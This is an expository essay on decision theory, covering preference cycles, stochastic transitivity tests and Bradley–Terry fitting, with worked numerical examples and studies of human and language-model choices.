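# Fitting utility functions to intransitive choices as a model of preference repair

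## What a preference cycle is and what it means to repair one

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are intransitive when it prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. They form a cycle if it also prefers C to A. People make cyclic choices in experiments, and so do language models. No utility function can match a cycle, because it gives each option a single number, and C's number cannot be higher than A's if A's is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists still have several procedures for turning cyclic choices into a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models fit a score to each option, while a Kemeny ordering contradicts as few of the choices as possible. Preference repair changes the preferences themselves so that they form a consistent ordering. A ranking fitted to an agent's past choices may differ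 from the one the agent would reach by repairing its preferences.

### Preferences, utility and the running example

A preference, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is an agent's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. If the agent finds each at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. Preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

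An ordinal utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. Complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options always have such a function. A cycle in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't have one, because it would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply u(A) > u(A).

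A cycle can arise from preferences that each seem sensible on their own, and not only from a slip. In an example of Schumm's, retold in the encyclopedia, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one.

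Now for some numbers. Suppose an agent faces each pair from A, B and C many times and has to pick one option every time. It picks A over B in 90% of trials, B over C in 80%, and C over A in 55%. These shares are its choice probabilities. The margin of a choice is the share of trials in its favour minus the share against, so the three margins are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. If we count the agent as preferring whatever it picks more often, it has a cycle. (Take the percentages as exact for now. With few trials, a 55% majority could easily be luck.)

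Giving up any one of the three choices breaks the cycle:

| Choice given up | Its margin | Ordering left, best first | Single trials that agree with the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 0.1 | A, B, C | 71.7% |
| B over C | 0.6 | C, A, B | 55.0% |
| A over B | 0.8 | B, C, A | 48.3% |

The last column assumes the same number of trials for each pair. The other three orderings of A, B and C each overturn two of the agent's choices instead of one.

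Most people who look at this table will want to give up the preference for C over A. That may well be right, but it needs a justification that the best-known arguments against cycles do not provide.

### What coherence arguments establish

The most famous of these arguments is the money pump. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she can compare packages of stamps and money, and that some fee above zero is always worth paying for a preferred swap, whatever she has paid before.

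An obvious reply is that the collector could foresee this. Gustafsson (2022) grants in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight defeats the simple version. Suppose only the last swap has a fee. A collector who looks ahead knows that, once they hold B, they will pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave them with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they keep C and pay nothing.

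Gustafsson then rearranges the offers. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter first offers to let it keep A for a small fee. If it refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it may swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. At the middle offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus a small fee, and the agent prefers A even with the fee. It pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole arrangement. Gustafsson's target is the cyclic structure of the preferences, which makes the opening choice sensible, rather than the choice itself.

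Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. It does not cover other failures of transitivity. For example, a drinker might be unable to tell apart cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar, but clearly prefer the first cup in a long row to the last. The classic pump also assumes that preferences are all-or-nothing, but the agent in the running example chooses probabilistically, so it would lose money on some attempts and not others. If the fees are too small to alter its choices and the trials are independent, it would accept all three of the collector's swaps in a row with probability 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%.

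Even if we accept the argument in full, it requires only that the agent get rid of the cycle. An agent with the ordering A, B, C refuses to swap A for C. One with C, A, B refuses to swap C for B, and one with B, C, A refuses to swap B for A. Any of these refusals is enough to stop the money pump.

Avoiding a money pump does little to determine which ranking an agent ends up with. One way out that Gustafsson considers is the Revision Approach, in which an agent that plans to turn down every offer changes its preferences to suit the plan. If it starts with A, it comes to prefer A to B and to C. It can keep its preference for B over C, so its ranking becomes A, B, C. If it starts with B, the same reasoning gives B, C, A, which reverses its 90% choice and keeps a 55% one. As an account of repair, the approach therefore makes the ranking depend on which option the agent happened to start with.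 Gustafsson rejects it as a defence of cyclic preferences, because an agent that must change its preferences to avoid exploitation seems to have had irrational ones to begin with.

Representation theorems leave the same gap. Such a theorem proves that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, rationalises it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes turning these theorems into tests and training penalties for AI systems, with a penalty that falls to zero once the behaviour can be rationalised. He states explicitly that coherence does not restrict which objective rationalises the behaviour. In the running example, a penalty of this kind would be zero for both orderings, A, B, C and B, C, A.

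### What a fitting method has to add

So the rule for choosing among the three orderings has to come from somewhere else. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the forum writer niplav represents options as points in a graph, with an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats. A repair method is then a function from any such graph to a set of consistent graphs, and the set may have more than one member. One of niplav's methods gives up as few arrows as possible. Counting arrows cannot settle a three-way cycle, however, and on the running example this method returns all three orderings in the table because each gives up exactly one arrow. Another forum essay, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, explains that whether a repaired ordering is the "right" one depends on the measure of distance somebody has chosen.

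Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, use the percentages to resolve intransitive choices in a medical decision analysis about treatments for cancer of the larynx. They assume that the judge has a fixed true preference for every pair, that the true preferences contain no cycle, and that each observed choice may be an error. They treat choices that are more stable over repeated trials as more intense, and trust them more. Given these assumptions, there are good statistical reasons to do so. A judge who picks the truly preferred option with probability 0.8 is 1,024 times as likely to pick it five times running as to pick the other one five times running. With probability 0.6, the ratio is only 7.6.

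One repair procedure starts with the most stable choices and adds whatever transitivity implies. In the running example, it would add A over B, then B over C, and infer A over C. The 55% choice of C over A would then have no effect, and the agent would end with the ranking A, B, C.

This kind of repair depends on the assumption that a true acyclic preference lies beneath the noise. Maas and his co-authors acknowledge this limit. If choices that never vary form a cycle, their procedure stops, because the cycle is then more likely to be genuine, and they recommend going back to the data or to the assumption. The procedure would therefore give the ornament shopper no ordering if she chose the same way every time.

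### Three uses of a fitted utility

Suppose a method has returned the ranking A, B, C for the running example. People can use that result in quite different ways, and a lot of confusion comes from not keeping those uses separate.

They can use it as a summary of the data. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and took the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent the choices were. A summary is good if it matches the choices. By this standard A, B, C does well: it agrees with 71.7% of single trials, and even somebody free to predict each pair separately, cycle and all, could reach only 75%. (Mazeika and colleagues go on to treat the fitted utilities as the models' values, which is a bigger step.)

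They can also use it as advice on what to prefer. Utility theory has always been used for both description and advice. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* presents its models as models of both rational and actual choice, and contrasts economics with chemistry, which doesn't advise benzene molecules on how to behave. Doctors who need to rank one treatment first want advice. A close match to past choices is not enough for this purpose, because C over A might be the only one of the three choices that the agent had thought through. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Inferring utility functions* doubts that it is right at all to approximate highly inconsistent human preferences with a utility function, and suggests that an AI might point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them.

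Finally, they can use it to predict that once this agent removes its cycle, it will prefer A to B to C. Only this use makes the fit a model of preference repair, and the prediction can be wrong even when the other uses succeed. They can test it by showing the agent its three choices, asking it to reconsider, and seeing which one it drops. If it drops its choice of A over B, the prediction was wrong, though the ranking A, B, C was still a fine summary and might even have been good advice.

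Nothing so far shows that such a prediction is reliable. Philosophers who care about a person's "ideally considered" preferences, those she would have after thorough and well-informed deliberation, face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work these out from her current preferences. Some authors go further and hold that people construct their preferences when they are asked, influenced by context and framing. If they are right, there may be no settled ordering beneath the noise for a method to recover.

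### Three things called a weak preference

The natural guess about repair is that an agent will give up whichever preference is weakest. But "weak" is ambiguous. (Logicians use "weak preference" for "at least as good as", which is not the sense at issue here.)

A preference is near-even when its choice probability is close to one half, as when the agent chooses C over A 55% of the time. This is the sense of "near-even" available to a method whose only data are choice frequencies.

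A small term is a consideration that adds little to an option's utility, but always in the same direction. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she takes the cup with less sugar to keep her intake down. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she takes three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Cutting down on sugar matters little to her, but it decides every choice between cups that taste the same to her. If she always chooses this way, her choice probabilities are all 100%, so the margins are all equal.

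Using a minor consideration to break ties does not by itself create a cycle. If one good takes absolute priority and a second decides only when the options are exactly equal in the first, the preference is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* calls such a preference lexicographic. The coffee drinker's preferences form a cycle because her ties are not exact, and two differences too small to taste add up to one she can taste.

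Her case is also a problem for the idea that repair means giving up as few choices as possible. She might decide that, since she likes sweet coffee, the sugar rule was never worth following one lump at a time. She would then rank three lumps over two and two over one, reversing two of her three choices to drop one small consideration. A method that minimizes reversals would not return that ordering.

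A noisy preference changes direction between trials, wordings or contexts. Andrews notes that a model may answer the same formal choice problem differently when the problem is reworded or its words are merely reordered. Imagine an agent that picks C over A in 95% of trials when the question lists C first, and in 15% when it lists A first. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the counts, which for this agent gives 55%, the figure in the running example. Yet the agent strongly favors C in one order and A in the other, so it is not close to indifferent in either. The pooled figure also cannot show which answer the agent would stand by if it saw both versions together.

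## Telling a real cycle from random variation

Random errors can produce a cycle in an agent's answers even when its preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the lower-ranked option with probability e on each trial. A researcher who asks about each pair once will see a cycle if the agent errs only on A against C, or if it errs on both of the other pairs and gets A against C right. These two cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which add up to e(1 − e). An agent that errs 10% of the time therefore shows a cycle in 9% of such samples, and one that errs 20% of the time does so in 16%.

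At an error rate of one half, an agent chooses at random and 25% of samples are cyclic, because three pairs with two possible answers each make eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of how female fish choose among three males, uses this baseline and treats choices as transitive only if transitive patterns occur more than 75% of the time. Ten options form 120 triples, so an agent that has no preferences and chooses at random will produce 30 cyclic triples on average.

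### Conditions on choice probabilities

With repeated trials, a researcher can use choice probabilities instead of single answers. P(A, B) is the probability that the agent picks A over B. In the running example, P(A, B) is 0.90, P(B, C) is 0.80 and P(A, C) is 0.45.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.5 whenever P(A, B) and P(B, C) both are. If it holds for every triple, some utility function matches all of the agent's majority choices. The running example violates this condition by only five percentage points.

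Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities, which here is 0.90. The idea is that the gap between A and C contains both smaller gaps, so it should be easier to see than either. Models that give each option a single score, such as Bradley–Terry, imply this condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate version, in which P(A, C) must exceed the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal. An agent with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 fails the strong condition but has no cycle, because its majority choices give the ordering A, B, C.

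Weak stochastic transitivity suits an agent that has one fixed ordering and errs less than half the time. It can mislead when the ordering changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a hypothetical student who keeps offering his advisor two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices across days.

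A different condition, the triangle inequality, allows for agents like her. Take the three choices that make up a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of them. If the agent draws an ordering afresh on each trial, from any mixture of orderings whatever, the probabilities of the three choices cannot add up to more than 2. Since P(C, A) is 1 − P(A, C), this is the same as

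P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy this for every triple can come from some mixture of orderings. The table applies the conditions to the running example, the advisor, and a second advisor from the same story, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time.

| Agent | P(A, B), P(B, C), P(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Left side of triangle inequality |
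|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 | fails | fails | 1.25, fails |
| First advisor | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | fails | fails | 1.00, holds |
| Second advisor | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | holds | fails | 1.10, fails |

The second advisor looks more sensible than the first, but no mixture of orderings could produce his choices. He might still have one fixed ordering and make mistakes, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%. So failing only the weak condition or only the triangle inequality is not enough to establish a cyclic preference. The running example fails both, and if its percentages are exact, neither a mixture of orderings nor a fixed ordering with errors can explain it. A mixture with errors cannot explain it either. Errors on fewer than half of trials only pull probabilities towards one half, so the mixture's probabilities for the other two pairs would have to be at least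 0.90 and 0.80 before errors, and P(A, C) would then stay at 0.5 or above.

### How many trials it takes

The percentages are never exact, and the near-even pair is the expensive one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a choice probability p in 80% of experiments, the number of trials is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 trials. Telling 55% from 50%, as for C over A in the running example, takes about 780. The formula is less accurate for the stronger preferences, but exact calculation gives 20 trials for the 80% choice and 12 for the 90% one.

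Many studies use ten or twenty trials per pair. If an agent picks one option 52% of the time, that option wins a majority of ten trials about 43% of the time, ties 24% of the time and loses 33% of the time. Ten trials per pair would reveal the running example's cycle in about 49% of experiments. An agent with the same first two probabilities that picks A over C 55% of the time has no majority cycle, but its choices would show one in about 25% of experiments. Observing a cycle therefore favors the first agent over the second by only two to one.

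The triangle inequality is easier to test here, because the running example exceeds the limit by 0.25. Fewer than 100 trials per pair are enough to rule out a mixture of orderings with the same reliability. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that the agent isn't switching between orderings long before knowing whether it chooses A or C more often.

More options also mean more chances to find a cycle by luck. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that testing each pair separately raises the rate of false alarms, and that the usual correction quickly weakens the test. They recommend testing all the inequalities at once.

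### People choosing between gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles. He used five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked nearly equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles and the better chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart. This rule has the same structure as the coffee drinker's rule about sugar.

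Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed the pattern. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's tests rejected it for five. One participant described almost exactly the predicted rule but doubted it would lead to intransitive choices. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

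People moving between consistent orderings can produce data that looks like a clear cycle. The first participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80%, d over e in 85%, and e over a in 85%. Any one ordering can agree with at most four of those five choices, so the shares from a mixture of orderings can total at most 4.0. This participant's shares total 4.1, and with 20 trials per pair, sampling error easily accounts for the difference. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight participants against the triangle inequalities, six had choice shares outside the limits, but only one was significantly outside (p = 0.01), with another at p = 0.05. They add that one positive result might be luck, since Tversky had picked the eight from eighteen people. Tversky had argued in advance that the selection was irrelevant to whether any given person violated the condition.

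Tversky also compared his results with a standard chi-square distribution, which does not apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. As Regenwetter and colleagues recount, Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every triangle inequality outright and two, both from the same person, violated them significantly. Counting cyclic triples would have been a poor way to identify these violations, because the two data sets contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while twelve of the others contained more than 29, including six that satisfied every inequality outright.

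These results show that a mixture of orderings can explain most of the data, but not that a mixture produced them. Five gambles can be ordered in 120 ways, and a mixture of those orderings can come close to a strong five-way cycle, as it does for Tversky's first participant. A person who always followed the rule Tversky's participant described would have cyclic preferences on every trial, but a few lapses could make their choices compatible with a mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects 76.6% of alternatives, but they drew those alternatives at random from everything a mixture rules out rather than from the patterns Tversky predicted.

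Choice frequencies may not be enough to tell a real cycle from random variation, so *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses response times. People tend to choose more slowly and make more errors when they are close to indifferent. If cycles came from noise, most should therefore contain at least one slow choice. In one data set, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices, and in another 90% did. The paper's formal method is stricter than this split. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that its conditions can hold for every choice in a cycle only if the underlying preferences are intransitive, whether or not the person also switches between preference orderings.

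This is good evidence that some human cycles are real, though it depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on the original study of the second data set, objected that its index of intransitivity was not based on a quantitative model of choice, and reclassified its participants. In the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found most often, people accepted a series of small trade-offs one at a time, then reversed their choice when they faced the total.

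### Cycles that come from the question

Language models add other sources of false cycles. For example, a model that always picks the first option listed will produce a cycle if a researcher asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". If the last question is "A or C?" instead, the same model appears to rank the options A, B, C.

A weaker bias towards the first option can still reverse the majority choice when a pair is nearly even. Suppose that, with no effect of position, a model would pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 55%, and that coming first triples an option's odds of being picked. In either order, the model still picks A over B at least 75% of the time and B over C at least 57%. But when C comes before A, it picks C 71% of the time, which creates a cycle that isn't in its underlying preferences. Averaging over the two orders removes the cycle, because the model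 then picks A over C 54% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something like this in twelve models. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and its variability, and had to answer with a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. Changing an option's position could change the value a model attached to it, but this changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent between the options.

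For the models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster calculate each choice probability exactly from the model's scores, so they do not need to sample thousands of answers. Each probability applies to only one prompt, however, and a different order or wording may change it.

Swapping the order of the options is therefore worth doing even when sampling error is not a concern. The researcher should check each order separately before averaging, because the average can hide a strong bias towards one position. A cycle that appears in both orders is much harder to attribute to position.

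Models that grade answers written by other models show how large the problem can be. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models judge pairs of long answers to the same question, and report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They set aside triples in which one answer had won both of its first comparisons, since those cannot form a cycle. If the rates leave such triples out, the coin-flip baseline is about 33% and not 25%. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of the two judges with the most cycles by nearly two percentage points, and barely changed GPT-4o's. That fits a role for position, but it is weak evidence. There are only three judges, and a swap can reverse many individual verdicts while leaving accuracy about the same. (Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles become rarer in more capable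 models.)

Wording can produce a cycle, as the advisor's teaching days did. If a model ranks the options A, B, C under one wording, B, C, A under another and C, A, B under a third, two-thirds of the pooled answers will favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. The researcher can avoid this by testing each wording separately.

A person who is indifferent between two gambles but has to choose one is counted as preferring it, and the same problem arises with models. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest letting participants say that they are indifferent. A model that must answer with one token does not have that option, and it has no room to reason before it chooses.

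### A test on ten Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied the psychologists' methods to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, three of them based on Tversky's. Six wordings presented the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes as bare numbers, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. For each wording, the researchers showed every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. They limited answers to one token because some base models gave rambling answers, including one that chose the first gamble,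 then the second, then neither.

Song and colleagues analyzed each wording separately but pooled the two orders, leaving 20 choices per pair. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. They compared two models, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings, each with a model that allows any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence against transitivity.

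Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below that line, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the wording that combined percentages with dollar signs. Of the 300 combinations of model, gambles and wording, one gave substantial evidence that majority choices formed a cycle, and the mixture failed there too. In the other nine combinations where the mixture failed, a fixed ordering with errors could still explain the choices.

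Strong real cycles were evidently uncommon here, but with 20 choices per pair, a cycle that depended on a 55% preference would usually go unnoticed. If the models saw the gambles as the study's table lists them, one set was also easier than Tversky's original, because two of its gambles have both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than a third gamble.

A model with no preferences can also pass the test. Choice probabilities of 50% on every pair satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. A model that always took the first gamble would pass too, because it would score exactly 10 out of 20 on every pair once the orders were pooled. Song and colleagues suspect that the chat and instruct models failed because their extra training made their answers more variable. But the pooled counts also fit another explanation, that the training gave those models preferences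 firm enough to fail the test, while the base models passed because they were closer to guessing.

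## Fitting a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian utility

The most common way to turn choice probabilities into a utility function is to fit a statistical model with one score per option. The model uses two options' scores to predict how often the agent will pick one over the other, and the researcher chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This procedure produces scores even when the choices contain a cycle. For the running example, it gives scores in the order A, B, C, but it weakens the agent's two strong preferences far more than is needed to remove the cycle.

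The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first such model in 1927. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed another, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Chess federations use related models, as do companies that train language models on people's choices between answers. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty separate arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry model.

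### The Bradley–Terry model and its win equation

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ. The probability that the agent picks i over j is

pᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An option with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of trials. An option's fitted utility is the logarithm of its strength, uᵢ = ln πᵢ, so the probability that option i beats option j is 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))). Only differences in utility matter, so adding 10 to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged.

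Under this formula, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the running example, the agent picks A over B at odds of 9 to 1 and B over C at 4 to 1. A Bradley–Terry agent with those odds would pick A over C at 36 to 1, or 97% of the time. The agent actually picks A over C 45% of the time, so no set of scores can match all three pairs exactly.

To see what the compromise is, let wᵢⱼ be the number of times the agent picked i over j, and nᵢⱼ the number of trials on that pair. If the trials are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant, the sum over all pairs of

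wᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ ln(1 − pᵢⱼ).

A small increase in uᵢ changes this total at a rate of Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ). At the maximum the rate is zero for every option, which gives the model's central equation:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.

The left side is the number of times the agent picked option i, across all opponents. The right side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for it. At the best fit, the two are equal for every option.

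If every pair has the same number of trials, the fitted ordering must therefore follow total wins. An option with a higher score than another has a better predicted chance against every third option, and a better than even chance against the other one. Its predicted total is higher, and so its observed total is too. (Ranking by total wins in this way is the Borda count.)

The fitted scores also don't depend on which opponents an option beat. Suppose an agent picked A over B in one trial, B over C in another and C over A in a third, and a researcher reverses all three results. Each option loses one win and gains one, so the totals and the fitted scores stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues also give the converse, that if comparisons are independent given the options' strengths, and total wins are all the data that matter for estimating those strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry. Using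 it therefore means accepting that the cyclic part of the choices has no bearing on the scores, at least when every pair has the same number of trials.

### An iterative fit, step by step

The win equation rarely has a solution in closed form, but rearranging it gives a way to compute one:

πᵢ = (total wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

The strengths appear on both sides, so the method starts with a guess and repeats. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out the version that Lester Ford described in 1957, which is also Zermelo's:

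1. Give every option a strength of 1.
2. Put the current strengths into the right-hand side and compute a new strength for each option.
3. Replace all the strengths at once, and repeat until they stop changing.

With 100 trials per pair, the running example has 135 wins for A, 90 for B and 75 for C. The first pass updates A's strength to 135 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35, and the second updates it to 135 / (100/2.25 + 100/2.10) = 1.47.

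| Pass | Strengths of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.35, 0.90, 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 1.47, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.631 | 0.553 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 1.51, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.691 |
| Limit | 1.54, 0.82, 0.67 | 0.652 | 0.552 | 0.698 |

Starting from equal strengths, the first pass makes the strengths proportional to total wins, so they are already in the right order. By the fifth pass, all three probabilities are correct to two decimal places.

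Each pass increases the likelihood, and if finite best-fitting scores exist, the method converges to them from any starting point. This reliability is much of the model's appeal. By contrast, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that parametric models that can represent a cycle lack the convexity that guarantees a single best fit.

Zermelo's method can be slow on large problems. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, study Newman's faster variant, which rearranges the same equation differently. On the running example, it needs two passes instead of five. Han and colleagues show that the variant has to use each new strength as soon as it is available, because it may never converge if it replaces all the strengths at once.

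### What the fit does to the running example

The fitted probabilities are 0.65 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.70 for A over C, compared with 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45 in the data. The fit weakens both strong preferences and reverses the slight preference for C over A. The fitted preference for B over C is about as weak as the preference for C over A was in the data.

The win equation requires the fit to preserve each option's total wins. With three options and equal numbers of trials per pair, the fit can change the choice probabilities only by shifting each one in the cycle by the same amount. Here it lowers each by 24.8 percentage points, so A over B falls from 90% to 65.2%, B over C from 80% to 55.2%, and C over A from 55% to 30.2%. Only C over A reverses, because it started just five points above 50%.

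An equal cut to all three probabilities must be 24.8 points to satisfy the rule about odds, which requires an agent to be equally likely to go round the cycle in either direction. In the data, the agent is 44 times as likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A as to make the three opposite choices. Subtracting 24.8 points makes the two sets of choices equally likely, at about 11% each. Subtracting five points would leave 85%, 75% and 50%, which contains no majority cycle but still violates the rule.

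Hamilton and colleagues describe another way to reach the same answer. Of all the choice probabilities that reproduce each option's win total, Bradley–Terry gives the set with the most entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every choice is 50–50. The fit therefore makes the agent look as undecided as those totals allow.

### The nearest model, and what it is nearest to

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that people often fit a Bradley–Terry model when its assumptions may not hold, and asks what they recover when they do. The standard answer uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For a single pair with observed probability p and fitted probability q, it is

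p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This divergence is zero when q equals p, and becomes very large when the model assigns a near-zero probability to something that happens often. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is minus the sum of these divergences, each multiplied by the number of trials on its pair, so the maximum-likelihood scores are the ones that minimize this weighted sum. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes the result as a pull towards the best transitive approximation.

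"Transitive" can refer to conditions on choice probabilities that differ greatly in strength. The table compares the running example with the nearest probabilities that satisfy each of several such conditions, weighting every pair equally.

| Choice probabilities | A over B | B over C | A over C | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest with weak stochastic transitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
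| Nearest with strong stochastic transitivity in the order A, B, C | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Nearest Bradley–Terry model (the fit) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Every pair even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Bradley–Terry with both strong preferences kept | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

Removing the majority cycle adds almost nothing to the divergence, since moving the choice probability for one pair by five percentage points is enough. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the further requirement that the preference for A over C be at least as strong as each of the other two preferences, with its exact strength fixed by the other two. The last row shows why the fit does not reverse C over A and leave the other two preferences unchanged. It would then have to predict A over C 97% of the time, when the agent picks C in more than half of trials.

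Flattening can therefore occur without a cycle. If an agent had the same two strong preferences but picked A over C 51% of the time, it would have no majority cycle, and the fit would still give 0.67, 0.57 and 0.74. Because of flattening, the fitted probabilities can also be a poor forecast of repaired preferences, even when the fitted order is right. An agent that noticed its cycle and dropped its preference for C over A would have no obvious reason to become less sure that it prefers A to B.

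### When some pairs have more trials

The fit weights each pair's divergence by its number of trials, so the fitted ordering can depend on how many trials the researcher schedules for each pair. Suppose the three percentages stay the same and only the number of trials between A and C increases. When A and C have twice as many trials as each of the other pairs, B and C tie. Above that, the order is A, C, B. At seven times as many, A and C tie, and above that the order is C, A, B.

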